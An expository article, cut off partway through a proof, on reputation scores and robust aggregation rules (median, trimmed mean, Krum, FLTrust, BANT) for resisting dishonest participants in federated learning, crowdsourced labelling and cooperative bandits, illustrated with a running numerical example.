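# Reputation scores against dishonest reporters in federated and crowdsourced learning

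## Learning from reports that cannot be checked

In machine learning, a reputation score is a number that rates a participant in a shared computation by what that participant has sent in so far. Engineers build these scores for projects in which many parties, often strangers to one another, train a model or estimate a quantity together, and some of them may lie. The coordinator, which is the server or organisation that combines the contributions, can give high scorers more weight, drop low scorers, or have high scorers check other participants' work. Papers call the participants clients, workers, agents or machines. "Reporter" covers them all, since each one sends a report and the coordinator decides how far to believe it.

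### Three ways of learning together

Federated learning trains one model on data that stay where they are, on people's phones or inside hospitals and banks. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, describe a round of it. The server picks some of the reporters and sends each the current model, $G_{t-1}$. Each reporter trains that model for a while on its own data, which shifts the model's parameters a little, and sends back the shift, $\Delta_i$, known as an update. The server adds a weighted average of the updates to the old model:

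$$G_t = G_{t-1} + \sum_i w_i \Delta_i$$

Here $w_i$ is reporter $i$'s share of the chosen reporters' combined training data. The next round starts from $G_t$. The server receives a long list of numbers from each reporter, but not the photographs or patient records used to compute them.

In crowdsourced labelling, the report is an answer to a question. A requester posts questions (is this comment abusive? which of these two replies is better?) on a platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific and pays workers to answer them. Each question goes to several workers so that the requester can compare their answers. This method assumes that the answers are independent and human, which has become less certain. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected free-text answers from crowds. Of those 100,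 44 had noticed answers written by a language model. The share who received such answers is probably higher, since the most experienced researchers noticed them more often (60% of those with over five years' practice).

In a cooperative bandit problem, several reporters choose among the same options, called arms, and each arm gives a random reward around a fixed, unknown average. *Robust Decentralized Multi-armed Bandits* (Hu, Wang and Chen, 2025) studies a version in which the averages lie between 0 and 1, and in every round each reporter pulls one arm, sees its reward and may send messages to its neighbours. Each reporter tries to minimise its regret, the total reward it loses by not pulling the best arm every time. If arm $k$ gives $\Delta_k$ less than the best arm on average, each pull of it adds $\Delta_k$ to the expected regret. Reporters have to pull some bad arms to find the best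 one, but they can divide those pulls among themselves by sharing their reward estimates. *Collaborating in Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents* (Barnea, Schlisselberg and Mansour, 2026) gives the example of hospitals that pool results from clinical trials, with the treatments as arms.

*Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (Bouchiha and Blanc, 2026) combines the federated and crowdsourced settings. A publisher posts a training task, almost anyone may sign up to do it for a reward, and past reputation helps decide who gets the job.

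### Why the coordinator cannot simply check

A coordinator could try to catch false reports by redoing the work, but *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) explains why this fails even inside a single data centre. If every machine repeats the same calculation on the same data, the machines can compare results, but they lose the benefit of dividing the work. If they do different work, none of them can tell whether another computed its update correctly on real data. Checking is even harder in federated learning, because the coordinator does not hold the data. Honest reporters with different data should also send different updates, so the coordinator has no single right answer to compare them with.

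Privacy protections can hide even the raw reports from the server. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that lets the server combine reporters' updates while hiding each one from everyone else. *Shielding Collaborative Learning* (2019) points out that a server using this method can no longer look for odd updates, and that if the finished model is damaged, nobody can tell who did it. Rating individual reports therefore requires giving up some of this protection or finding a way around it. According to Chen and colleagues, more than half of the industrial platforms do not use secure aggregation, so their reports are still readable.

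Cryptography can also prove that a reporter did the prescribed work. *OPFL* (2026) has reporters commit to their evidence before they learn which parts an auditor will inspect, so a reporter who skipped the training risks exposure. But the proof covers only the calculation, so a reporter who follows every instruction on poisoned data passes the audit. The bandit setting has a similar gap. Barnea and colleagues assume that the environment signs each reward, so nobody can invent one, but a reporter can still withhold its results.

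Labels may have no truth to check against. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 ways of rewarding people for honest answers that nobody can verify, such as the side effects a patient felt or a forecast for the distant future. He advises avoiding all of them when verification is possible, because a payment based on how well an answer matches the truth does not depend on other people's answers. In theory, even a small chance of a later check makes honest answers the best choice, at least for people who care only about their expected payment.

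A coordinator that holds the training data can test each report directly. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 72 billion parameters over the internet with unvetted contributors. A validator (a party that checks contributions) measures the model's error on a small batch of the training text before and after applying one contributor's update. The larger the fall in error, the better the score. Each contributor is also assigned its own portion of the text, and one whose update helps more on random text than on its own portion gets a negative score, which discourages copying. This works because the validator can also read the training text. Hospitals cannot give a coordinator that access, so their reports have to be judged by comparing them with each other.

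### Who sends false reports, and why

In much of the literature, a Byzantine reporter is one that may behave in any way. The term covers both malice and broken hardware, but for many purposes that difference is unimportant, and how a reporter misbehaves matters much more.

An estimate attacker sends false estimates, updates or labels. In federated learning, Chen and colleagues distinguish attackers who want the model to perform badly in general from those who plant a backdoor, a flaw that shows only when a particular trigger appears in the input. A backdoored model can pass ordinary tests.

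A protocol attacker disrupts the procedure by which a group without a central server agrees on a result. In the model that Hu and colleagues use, such a reporter may tell different neighbours different things. Xu and Klabjan (2024), in *Decentralized Blockchain-based Robust Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandit*, consider a reporter who takes a turn at leading the vote and signs two conflicting messages. Its reward estimates can be flawless, so checking them won't expose it, but the conflicting signatures will. Xu and Klabjan prove that if the honest reporters can recognise the double signers and ignore their estimates, learning succeeds with honest reporters making up little more than a quarter of the whole. The result requires that those who attack only the estimates be fewer than the honest reporters, and that those who attack the voting be fewer than half of all reporters.

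*Free-riders in Federated Learning* (2019) defines a free rider as a client who makes up an update and passes it off as the result of local training, in order to receive the finished model. Some free riders have no data or computing power, and according to *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) they typically send random noise. Others have both but hold them back. With little effort, they can subtract one earlier version of the shared model from another and send the difference, which looks much like an honest update. Free riders on a labelling platform can click at random or paste in a chatbot's answer.

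In a bandit problem, a reporter can free-ride without sending anything false, by pulling the arm that looks best so far and leaving the doubtful ones to the others. Barnea and colleagues deter this without any score. In their scheme, reporters first show each other which arms they pulled, and only those who pulled the arm the plan assigned to them see the others' rewards. If rewards were shared first, a reporter could pull its favourite arm, collect everyone's results for that round and then leave.

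### One extreme report and a plain average

The rest of the discussion uses one small example. Ten reporters estimate a quantity whose true value is 0.50, such as the average reward of an arm. Seven are honest, but their estimates vary because each has seen limited data: 0.46, 0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.54. The other three are dishonest and all report 0.80. The seven honest reports average exactly 0.50, but all ten average 0.59, because each dishonest report raises the average by 0.03.

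An error of 0.09 may seem bearable, but these are timid liars. Take the seven honest reporters and add just one dishonest one, and suppose that nothing limits what a reporter may send. If that reporter wants the average of the eight to come out at 0.80, it works out that the reports must add up to $8 \times 0.80 = 6.40$, that the honest ones add up to 3.50, and sends the difference, 2.90. It could have produced any other figure just as easily. Blanchard and colleagues prove this for every rule that multiplies the reports $V_1, \ldots, V_n$ by fixed non-zero weights $\lambda_i$ and adds them up. A reporter $n$ who wants the result $U$ sends

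$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U - \sum_{i<n} \lambda_i V_i\Big)$$

and the sum comes out at $U$. The same holds when the reports are vectors with millions of entries.

The formula requires the attacker to know everyone else's report. Chen and colleagues think this is unrealistic in federated learning, because the attacker would have to wait for the slowest honest device and might miss the deadline for its own upload. This is a fair objection to the exact attack, but averaging remains vulnerable because an attacker who knows none of the other reports can still ruin the result by sending an enormous number.

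Limits on the size of reports help more. If every estimate must lie between 0 and 1, the single liar among eight can do no worse than report 1, which moves the average to about 0.56. Model updates have no natural limit, so a coordinator has to impose one. The *Covenant-72B* run, for example, rescales every contribution relative to the median size. Even then, a group of liars who stay within the limits can push the average steadily in one direction.

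The damage extends beyond the estimate. Vial, Shakkottai and Srikant (2020) showed in *Robust Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* that, with the bandit algorithms of the time, a single malicious participant was enough to leave honest reporters with no better guarantee than if each had worked alone. Practice has been slow to change. All fourteen federated learning platforms that Chen and colleagues compared support the weighted average, and eleven list no security guarantee.

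Whether three dishonest reporters in ten is realistic depends on the setting. Bouchiha and Blanc use the same proportion (6 of 20) in their experiments. Chen and colleagues object that many published attacks need 20% to 50% of reporters to be malicious, and that breaking into that many phones would cost a great deal. Three in ten seems more plausible where anyone can sign up, because one person can open many accounts.

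### From report to score and back

Blanchard and colleagues note that the server could undo the harm by setting the liar's weight to zero, if only it had some means of telling who the liar is. A reputation score is an attempt to supply one. The systems differ in detail, but nearly all of them run through the same loop:

1. Each reporter $i$ sends a report $x_i$.
2. The coordinator computes a consensus $c$ from all the reports. A sensible choice is a robust one, such as a median or a trimmed mean, which a minority of false reports can move only a little.
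3. The coordinator measures each reporter's gap, $|x_i - c|$, or the distance between two vectors if the reports are model updates.
4. A formula turns the gap into a score, with smaller gaps earning higher scores.
5. The coordinator uses the scores to weight the reports, to exclude some reporters or to choose validators.
6. The next round begins, and the old scores carry over into it in some form.

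If the consensus in the example were exactly 0.50, the honest reporters would have gaps of at most 0.04 and the dishonest ones a gap of 0.30. Almost any sensible formula would then rank the seven honest reporters above the three dishonest ones.

Xu and Klabjan's bandit system follows this pattern closely. It squares the gaps, sums them over all the arms, lowers a reporter's score as the total rises, and makes the highest scorers validators. Bouchiha and Blanc start every reporter at a neutral 0.5 and raise or lower the score according to whether the reporter's updates pass a filter. The scores then influence how the filter treats the next round's updates. *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li, 2018) presents an earlier, related method without an explicit score. It keeps a running average of each machine's reports over the rounds and permanently removes a machine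 whose average is too far from where an honest machine's should be.

Bouchiha and Blanc state that their score measures "agreement with robust consensus". Agreement and honesty coincide in the example, but they can easily differ. Lehmann describes a labelling game that rewards two players when their answers match. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to type "lynx", because the other player probably will not know the species. The rule therefore rewards people for guessing the majority's answer and withholding what they know. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer version of the problem, in which workers who all copy from similar chatbots may agree with one another more closely than workers who thought about the question.

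If the proportions in the example are reversed, so that seven reporters say 0.80 and three honest ones say something near 0.50, the median becomes 0.80, the liars have gaps of zero, and the loop expels the honest reporters. Even with seven honest reporters, a more careful liar could say 0.54, as one of them does. The two would then have the same gap, and no formula that uses only this round's gaps could separate them. The coordinator never sees the true value and can only compare reports with each other. When does a small gap show that a reporter is honest, rather than just in agreement with the others?

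## Choosing the consensus that reports are compared with

A small gap between a report and the consensus is evidence of honesty only when the consensus lies near the honest reports, which a plain average cannot ensure. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) describes more robust rules by two numbers, the breakdown point and a constant $c$. The breakdown point is the largest share of false reports that a rule can withstand, and it cannot exceed one half. Below that point, if a share $\delta$ of the reports is false and $\rho$ measures how much the honest reports differ, the expected squared distance between the rule's output and the honest average is at most $c\,\delta\rho^2$. When the honest reporters agree exactly, $\rho$ is 0 and the rule returns their common value.

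### Four rules that resist a minority

To take the median, the coordinator sorts the reports and picks the middle one, or the average of the middle two if the number of reports is even. In the running example, with three of the ten reporters saying 0.80, the middle two reports are 0.51 and 0.52, so the median is 0.515. The liars have moved it 0.015 from the truth, compared with 0.09 for the average. They cannot move it further up, because the middle two reports stay the same whether the liars send 0.80 or 80,000.

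The trimmed mean drops the $k$ highest and the $k$ lowest reports and averages the rest. With the reports sorted as $x_{(1)} \le \dots \le x_{(n)}$, it is

$$\frac{1}{n-2k}\sum_{i=k+1}^{n-k} x_{(i)}$$

Dropping the three lowest and three highest reports leaves 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.54, whose mean is 0.5175. The coordinator has to choose $k$, the number dropped at each end, without knowing how many liars there are, and choosing too low is the worse mistake. With $k=2$, one of the 0.80s remains and the mean rises to 0.56. With $k=4$, only the middle two reports remain, so their mean is the median.

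Model updates are long lists of numbers. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) applies the median and the trimmed mean to each position in the list separately. The result can combine numbers from different reporters, so it may not match any one reporter's update.

The geometric median treats each update as a single point in space. It is the point $z$ with the smallest total distance to all the reports, where each report may carry a weight $w_i$:

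$$\arg\min_z \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \,\lVert z - x_i\rVert$$

For single numbers with equal weights, the geometric median is the ordinary median. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019) uses a classical bound on its error. If false reports hold a share $\theta$ of the total weight, with $\theta$ below one half, the geometric median's distance from the truth is at most $2(1-\theta)/(1-2\theta)$ times that of the worst honest report. That factor is 3.5 when $\theta$ is 0.3, 11 at 0.45 and 51 at 0.49, so the guarantee becomes useless before $\theta$ reaches one half, where it fails entirely.

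Pillutla and his co-authors compute this median from a few secure averages, which takes three times the usual communication. The server never sees an individual update, so it gets a robust consensus but can't score devices by how far their updates are from it. The method also needs every device to carry out its part of the averaging faithfully.

Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues propose, picks one of the reports instead of blending them. The obvious way to do this is to pick the report with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others, but two liars can defeat it together. Take the seven honest reports, and let one liar send 2.90 and the other 0.80. The average of all nine is now exactly 0.80, and the average is always the point with the smallest sum of squared distances, so the second liar wins. Krum avoids this by counting only near neighbours. With $f$ the number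 of liars to withstand, each report's score is

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N(i)} \lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2$$

where $N(i)$ holds the $n-f-2$ reports closest to $x_i$, and the lowest score wins. In the running example each report has five such neighbours. The false reports score 0.23, while 0.49 and 0.51 tie for the lowest score at 0.0024. Krum breaks the tie by taking the reporter with the smaller identifier. The proof requires $2f+2<n$, so ten reporters can withstand three liars, one fewer than with the median. Krum also needs a value for $f$, and *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) analyses what happens when the coordinator supplies an estimate.

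Multi-Krum keeps the $m$ best reports and averages them. Blanchard and colleagues proved a version that reruns Krum after removing each winner, provided that $n-m>2f+2$, where $f$ of the $n$ reporters are dishonest. They left open whether the simpler version works, which scores every report once and keeps the $m$ with the lowest scores. Bouchiha and Blanc use the simpler version and keep 13 of 20 reporters when six are dishonest, whereas the proven version would allow at most five. In their main tests it still caught at least 96% of the attackers. But because the quota is fixed, the rule flags seven of 20 honest reporters, or 35%, even when nobody attacks.

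*Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) compares all four rules by the same measure. A rule is $(f,\kappa)$-robust if, whichever $n-f$ reports are treated as the honest ones, the squared distance between the rule's output and their average is at most $\kappa$ times their variance. No rule can get $\kappa$ below $f/(n-2f)$. The table applies the paper's formulas, which leave out constant factors, to ten reporters.

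| Rule | Result in the example | Most liars among ten | $\kappa$ with one liar | $\kappa$ with three liars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.515 | 4 | 1.27 | 3.06 |
| Geometric median | 0.51 to 0.52 | 4 | 1.27 | 3.06 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.5175 | 4, if $k=4$ | 0.14 | 1.31 |
| Krum | 0.49 or 0.51 | 3 | 1.13 | 1.75 |
| Lower limit for any rule | | 4 | 0.13 | 0.75 |

These are worst cases, and in the example the median happens to be closer to the truth than the trimmed mean. The table also shows that the median and Krum lose accuracy even when almost everyone is honest. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, measured this loss on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With no attack, a model trained with plain averaging misclassified 16% of the test images, compared with 24% for the trimmed mean, 25% for the median and 54% for Krum. Cao and colleagues attribute this to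 the honest updates that the robust rules leave out.

Some error remains under every rule. Suppose each of $n$ reporters holds $s$ data points from the same source and a share $\alpha$ of the reporters is dishonest. For a standard class of problems, Yin and colleagues prove that no method can have an error of lower order than

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{s}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{sn}}$$

Recruiting more reporters shrinks the second term but not the first. If one in ten reporters always lies, a larger crowd eventually stops helping, and only more data per reporter reduces the error further. The trimmed mean reaches this rate. The median's error has an extra term of order $1/s$, which matters when each reporter holds little data.

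### Why half is the limit

Six liars in ten are enough to turn the median against the honest reporters, as seven were. If the six liars report 0.80 and the four honest reports are 0.48, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.52, the median is again 0.80, and the honest reporters rank last, with gaps of 0.28 to 0.32. The trimmed mean with $k=3$ is 0.73, which also ranks them last. Krum does no better, because each liar's report has five identical neighbours.

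If half the reporters may be dishonest, no formula can guarantee a consensus close to the honest answer. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (2022) proves this with two equal groups, one whose honest answer is −1 and one whose honest answer is +1. Either group could be the honest one, so a method with a guarantee would have to produce a result close to both −1 and +1 from the same reports, which is impossible. Likewise, if five reporters say about 0.50 and five say 0.80, the coordinator receives the same ten numbers whichever group is lying.

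In practice, attacks succeed when well under half of the reporters are dishonest. Cao and colleagues trained models on handwritten digits with 100 reporters and used attacks designed for particular rules. With Krum, the model's error rate was 90%, no better than guessing, when 10% of the reporters were dishonest. With the median and the trimmed mean, the error rate passed 85% when 40% were dishonest. Differences between honest reporters also lower the share of dishonest ones that training can tolerate. In an experiment in *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) where each honest reporter held a different class of digit, training broke down before a quarter of the reporters were dishonest.

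### Comparing reports with clean data

The impossibility argument assumes that the coordinator has only the reports to go on. FLTrust, the method of Cao and colleagues, gives it a small clean dataset of its own, typically 100 examples. In each round the server trains on these examples just as a reporter would, which produces its own update $g_0$. It then scores reporter $i$'s update $g_i$ by direction:

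$$TS_i = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\langle g_i, g_0\rangle}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert g_0\rVert}\right)$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two updates. It is 1 if they point the same way and negative if they point in broadly opposite directions, in which case the reporter gets a trust score of zero. The server then rescales every update to the length of $g_0$, so that no reporter gains influence by sending a huge one, and averages the rescaled updates, weighted by trust score.

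The clean data can be used to judge reports but cannot replace the reporters. On the digit task, a server that trained only on its own 100 examples had a 21% error rate, against 5% for FLTrust. When the server's update was added to the average with a full score of 1, an attack tailored to the method raised the error rate to 94%.

With this reference, the honest reporters no longer need to be a majority. Under known attacks on the digit task, FLTrust stayed close to the accuracy of unattacked averaging with up to 90% of reporters dishonest. Against attackers who knew the method and optimised against it, it tolerated a dishonest share of up to 40% to 60%, depending on the dataset. Cao and colleagues also prove a bound on the final error for any number of attackers, but the proof assumes a strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) loss, which neural networks do not have. The remaining error in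 the bound also grows with the square root of the number of model parameters and falls only with the square root of the number of clean examples. With 100 examples and a large network, the bound is too loose to be informative, so the evidence for FLTrust comes from its experiments.

They also tested unrepresentative clean data by drawing a growing share of the 100 examples from a single class. A representative set would have 10% from each class. The table gives the percentage of test images that the finished model got wrong. In the attacked runs, a fifth of the reporters were dishonest.

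| Share of clean data from one class | 10% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, no attack | 5 | 6 | 8 | 11 | 80 |
| Digits, tailored attack | 6 | 8 | 13 | 90 | 90 |
| Photographs, no attack | 18 | 18 | 21 | 90 | 90 |
| Photographs, tailored attack | 20 | 27 | 68 | 90 | 90 |

Moderate bias does little harm, but beyond some point the method fails abruptly. On the photographs it fails at 80% bias, even with no attackers. The running example shows why. With six liars at 0.80, a coordinator whose own measurements give 0.52 ranks all four honest reporters first. If skewed measurements give 0.65 instead, the honest reporter at 0.48 falls behind the liars, and above 0.66 all four do. The next section gives the exact condition for scores in general.

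Attackers may also poison the clean data, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that this could defeat the method. They expect a company can avoid this cheaply by having employees produce the examples. That is plausible for typing or digit recognition but would be harder for rare diseases.

Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues (2025), in *Trial and Trust*, object that FLTrust's theory assumes every reporter's data come from the same distribution, which federated learning seldom offers. Their own method, BANT, also keeps clean data on the server but uses them differently. The server computes a trial function $\hat f$, the model's average error on its $N$ clean examples. Then, much like the validator in the *Covenant-72B* run, it tries out each update separately on the current model $x^t$, with step size $\gamma$, and records how far the error falls:

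$$\theta_i = \hat f(x^t) - \hat f(x^t - \gamma g_i)$$

An update that raises the error counts as zero. The server divides each positive value by their sum, then blends the resulting shares with last round's weights, giving the new shares a fraction $\beta$ of the total. It leaves out any update that failed the trial this round, regardless of the weight its sender has built up.

BANT needs one honest reporter instead of a majority. The proof of its main guarantee assumes that the trial function is smooth and convex, that honest updates are right on average with limited noise $\sigma^2$, and that honest reporters' data are similar. Similar means that no honest reporter's true gradient, the direction in which its own error rises fastest, strays too far from the overall one. The constant $\delta_1$ measures the part of this difference that remains even at the best model. Attackers may know everything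 that the other reporters compute. If $G$ of the $n$ reporters are honest, then after $T$ rounds the average squared gradient, which is zero at a perfect solution, is at most

$$\frac{4n}{\beta G}\cdot\frac{\hat f(x^0)-\hat f^{*}}{\gamma T} + 6L\gamma\sigma^2 + 3\delta_1 + 4\zeta(N)$$

Here $\hat f^{*}$ is the lowest possible trial error, and $L$ measures how sharply the trial function curves. The first term shrinks with more rounds, though ten times more slowly if only one reporter in ten is honest. Smaller steps reduce the second term. The last two terms never vanish. One comes from differences between reporters' data. The other, $\zeta(N)$, comes from having only $N$ clean examples and shrinks roughly as $1/N$. More clean examples of the wrong kind would therefore not change $\delta_1$.

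Molodtsov and colleagues tested BANT on detecting atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in heart recordings from five hospitals. The clean data were 100 recordings from a separate public collection. The researchers scored each model by the square root of the product of its sensitivity and specificity, so 1 is perfect and a model that always gives the same answer gets 0. When 80% of the hospitals sent the honest average multiplied by −0.5, BANT scored 0.946 and FLTrust 0.061. Without an attack, both scored about 0.95. This is encouraging because the clean data came from outside the five hospitals, but unlike FLTrust's experiment, this one did not vary how unrepresentative the clean data were.

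### When past scores shape the next consensus

A coordinator that has scores from earlier rounds can use them to weight the reports when it computes the new consensus. That consensus then determines the next scores, so the calculation is circular. Whether the weighting helps depends mostly on where the calculation starts.

Suppose the coordinator uses a weighted median, the point at which the sorted reports reach half the total weight. Everyone starts with weight 1, and after each round the coordinator halves the weight of anyone whose gap exceeds 0.10. In the example with three liars, the consensus starts at 0.515 and the liars lose half their weight. If everybody sends the same reports again, the next consensus is 0.51 and the one after that is 0.50, the true value. With six liars, the consensus starts at 0.80 and the honest reporters lose weight instead. The liars' share of the total weight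 rises from 60% to 75% and then to 86%, which entrenches the error.

Honest reporters therefore need to hold most of the weight, not just outnumber the liars, which is why Pillutla and colleagues state the bound they use in terms of weight. Three liars with perfect records and a weight of 1 each will outvote seven honest reporters whose weights have fallen to 0.4 each, because the liars' total weight is 3 and the honest reporters' is 2.8. The consensus is then 0.80, although only 30% of the reporters are lying. An attacker can try to cause this by behaving well first, and a coordinator can cause it by accident if it scores honest reporters with unusual data too harshly.

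One way to limit the danger is to let reputation into the consensus gradually, as Bouchiha and Blanc do. Their system first averages each update with its nearest neighbours (nearest-neighbour mixing). The weights in that average blend equal shares with reputation shares, and reputation has no weight at the start. Multi-Krum then selects among the mixed updates without using reputation weights. They argue that this loop between reputation and filtering makes it harder for attackers to gain influence over time. In their experiments, however, it caught almost exactly the same attackers as the same filter without reputation, and backdoor success differed only in the third decimal place.

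*Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020) presents SafeguardSGD, which permanently removes suspected machines but, with high probability, keeps the honest ones. The server adds up each machine's updates over a window of rounds. As its reference it takes any machine's total that has the totals of more than half of the original $m$ machines within a distance $\mathfrak{T}$, and it removes every machine whose total is more than $2\mathfrak{T}$ from that reference. Fewer than half the machines are dishonest, so at least one of those within $\mathfrak{T}$ of the reference is honest. With $\mathfrak{T}$ set properly, honest totals lie within $\mathfrak{T}$ of each other with high probability, so every honest machine is within $2\mathfrak{T}$ of the reference and is kept. The server always requires a majority of the original $m$ machines, even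 after removals. If it required only a majority of the remaining machines, each wrongful removal would make the next one easier. The proof assumes that all honest machines' updates are noisy versions of the same gradient.

BANT avoids the problem in another way, by testing reporters on clean data that do not depend on anyone's score. A bad weight can last for a while, but it cannot alter the reporter's next test. Molodtsov and colleagues say that the memory in their formula helps honest reporters through a bad round but also helps dishonest ones keep their weight during an attack. Their second method, AutoBANT, drops the memory and recalculates the weights from scratch every round.

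### Networks without a coordinator

In some networks nobody collects all the reports, and each reporter sees only its neighbours' values. Ramos, Silvestre and Silvestre (2021), in *A Discrete-time Reputation-based Resilient Consensus Algorithm for Synchronous or Asynchronous Communications*, have every reporter keep its own scores. The values lie between 0 and 1. Reporter $i$ rates neighbour $j$ by how far $j$'s value lies from those of all the reporters $i$ can see:

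$$\tilde c_{ij} = 1 - \frac{1}{|N_i|}\sum_{v \in N_i} |x_j - x_v|$$

Here $N_i$ is the set of $i$'s neighbours, including $i$. If all ten reporters in the running example could see each other, the liars would be rated 0.79 and the honest reporters 0.87 to 0.90. Reporter $i$ then rescales these ratings so that the best neighbour gets 1 and the worst get 0, replaces the zeros with a small weight that shrinks every round, and replaces its own value with the weighted average. The small weight prevents an early disagreement from immediately cutting a neighbour off, but if it starts too large, an attacker can go unnoticed and pull the result its way.

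The method requires that the honest reporters form a connected network and that each honest reporter and its neighbours, taken together, be more than half honest. An honest majority in the whole network is not enough. In a network with three liars among ten reporters, an honest reporter that hears from one other honest reporter and all three liars sees five values, including its own, of which three are false, so it will side with the liars. Sparse networks are therefore easier to attack than the overall share of liars suggests.

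Under these conditions, Ramos and colleagues prove that honest reporters converge quickly to a common value and never wrongly identify an honest neighbour as an attacker. To prove this, they also assume that each attacker's value settles over time, and that attackers don't send different values to different neighbours, create extra accounts, or lie in the first round. They rule out first-round lies because these would be undetectable. A reporter that starts at a false 0.80 and then follows every rule behaves exactly like an honest reporter that measured 0.80. The guarantee therefore covers reporters that tamper with the process of reaching agreement, but not those that only start with a false estimate.

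## Turning distance from the consensus into a score that ranks honest reporters first

A score based on gaps ranks every honest reporter above every dishonest one exactly when the largest honest gap is smaller than the smallest dishonest gap:

$$\max_{i\ \text{honest}} |x_i-c| \;<\; \min_{i\ \text{dishonest}} |x_i-c|$$

This state is called separation. If the reports are single numbers and the liars all send the same value, higher than any honest report, separation requires the consensus to be below the midpoint between the lowest honest report and the lie. In the running example, the midpoint between 0.46 and 0.80 is 0.63, so the median of 0.515 separates the groups, and even the plain average of 0.59 would.

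If the three liars say 0.55 instead, the midpoint falls to 0.505, but the median is still 0.515 and separation fails. The liars are 0.035 from the median, as far as the honest reporter at 0.48 and closer than the honest reporter at 0.46, who is 0.055 away. The liars would have ranked last with a consensus of exactly 0.50, so an error of 0.015 in the consensus is enough to keep them from ranking last.

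### The score of Xu and Klabjan

Xu and Klabjan (2024) remark that earlier work on choosing validators by reputation mostly looked at practical performance and offered little theory. Their own paper proves that a gap-based score achieves separation but reports no experiments.

In their bandit system, each reporter $i$ sends an estimate $x_{ij}$ of the average reward of every arm $j$. The validators take a trimmed mean for each arm, drop every report more than $\varepsilon/2$ away from it, and average the rest. They blend the result into a running average over the rounds, which serves as the consensus $c_j$. Each validator also sends a value $y_{ij}$ during validation, and an honest validator sends the agreed one. With $K$ arms, the score $R_i$ is

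$$U_i=-\sum_{j=1}^{K}\Big[(x_{ij}-c_j)^2+\varepsilon^2\,(y_{ij}-c_j)^2\Big],\qquad R_i=G(U_i)$$

The first penalty is for false estimates, and the second, weighted by $\varepsilon^2$, is for sending a different value during validation. A reporter with no gaps has $U_i=0$, and every other reporter has $U_i<0$. The designer must fix $\varepsilon$ in advance as the smallest distortion expected from an estimate attacker. $G$ can be any non-decreasing function.

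In the running example with one arm, the liars at 0.80 and $\varepsilon=0.3$, the cut-off of 0.15 around the trimmed mean of 0.5175 removes the three liars' reports. The other seven reports average exactly 0.50. If this average is the consensus, the honest reporters farthest from it, at 0.46 and 0.54, have $U=-0.0016$, and the liars have $U=-0.09$.

### What the formula can and cannot contribute

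Ranking honest reporters first requires three conditions that are easy to confuse. The score must fall as the gap from the consensus grows, the gaps of honest and dishonest reporters must not overlap, and $G$ must not erase the difference between them.

Many formulas meet the first condition. In *Reputation systems and nonnegativity*, de Kerchove and Van Dooren give each rater of websites, films and other objects a weight $g(d)$, where $d$ is the average squared distance between the rater's votes and the consensus. They require $g$ to be positive and to decrease as $d$ grows, and suggest three functions, each with a constant $k$ that sets how steeply it falls. The table applies these functions to the running example, with the median as the consensus and the liars at 0.80.

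| Function | Liars (0.80) | Worst honest reporter (0.46) | Honest reporter at 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $d^{-k}$, $k=1$ | 12 | 331 | 40,000 |
| $e^{-kd}$, $k=10$ | 0.44 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| $1-kd$, $k=10$ | 0.19 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

All three produce the same ranking but very different weights. Under $d^{-1}$, one honest reporter gets 121 times the weight of another only because its report is closer to the median.

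A larger $k$ is recommended to separate honest raters from dishonest ones more sharply, but it helps only if the honest raters already have smaller gaps. With the liars at 0.55 and the exponential formula at $k=10$, the liars score 0.99 and the honest reporter at 0.46 scores 0.97. Raising $k$ to 500 lowers these scores to 0.54 and 0.22, so the liars still score higher. No choice of $g$ or $G$ can change whether the gaps overlap, because that depends on the reports and the consensus. De Kerchove and Van Dooren acknowledge that the main criticism of such formulas is that they penalise people who often disagree with the average opinion.

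Xu and Klabjan's definition requires only that $G(u_1)\le G(u_2)$ whenever $u_1\le u_2$. A constant function satisfies this, but it gives everyone the same score. In their proof, they show that each dishonest reporter has a lower $U$ than each honest one and conclude that $G(U)$ must be lower too, which doesn't follow if $G$ is constant. Requiring $G$ to be strictly increasing fixes this step.

$G$ only has to take different values at the lowest honest $U$ and the highest dishonest $U$, so a pass mark can be enough. In the example, a pass mark at $U=-0.01$ gives every honest reporter one score and every liar a lower one. With a pass mark at $-0.001$, the honest reporters at 0.46 and 0.54 would fail along with the liars. A designer who does not know where the groups divide is safer with a function that increases everywhere.

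### Why honest reporters should rank first

The core of the proof divides $\varepsilon$ into quarters. With the slips discussed below corrected, it runs as follows.

1. During a burn-in period, every reporter pulls the arms in turn. By the end, each honest estimate is, with high probability, within $\varepsilon/4$ of the arm's true average reward.
2. The consensus is then also within $\varepsilon/4$ of the truth.
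3. An honest reporter's gap is at most the sum of these two errors, so it is below $\varepsilon/2$.
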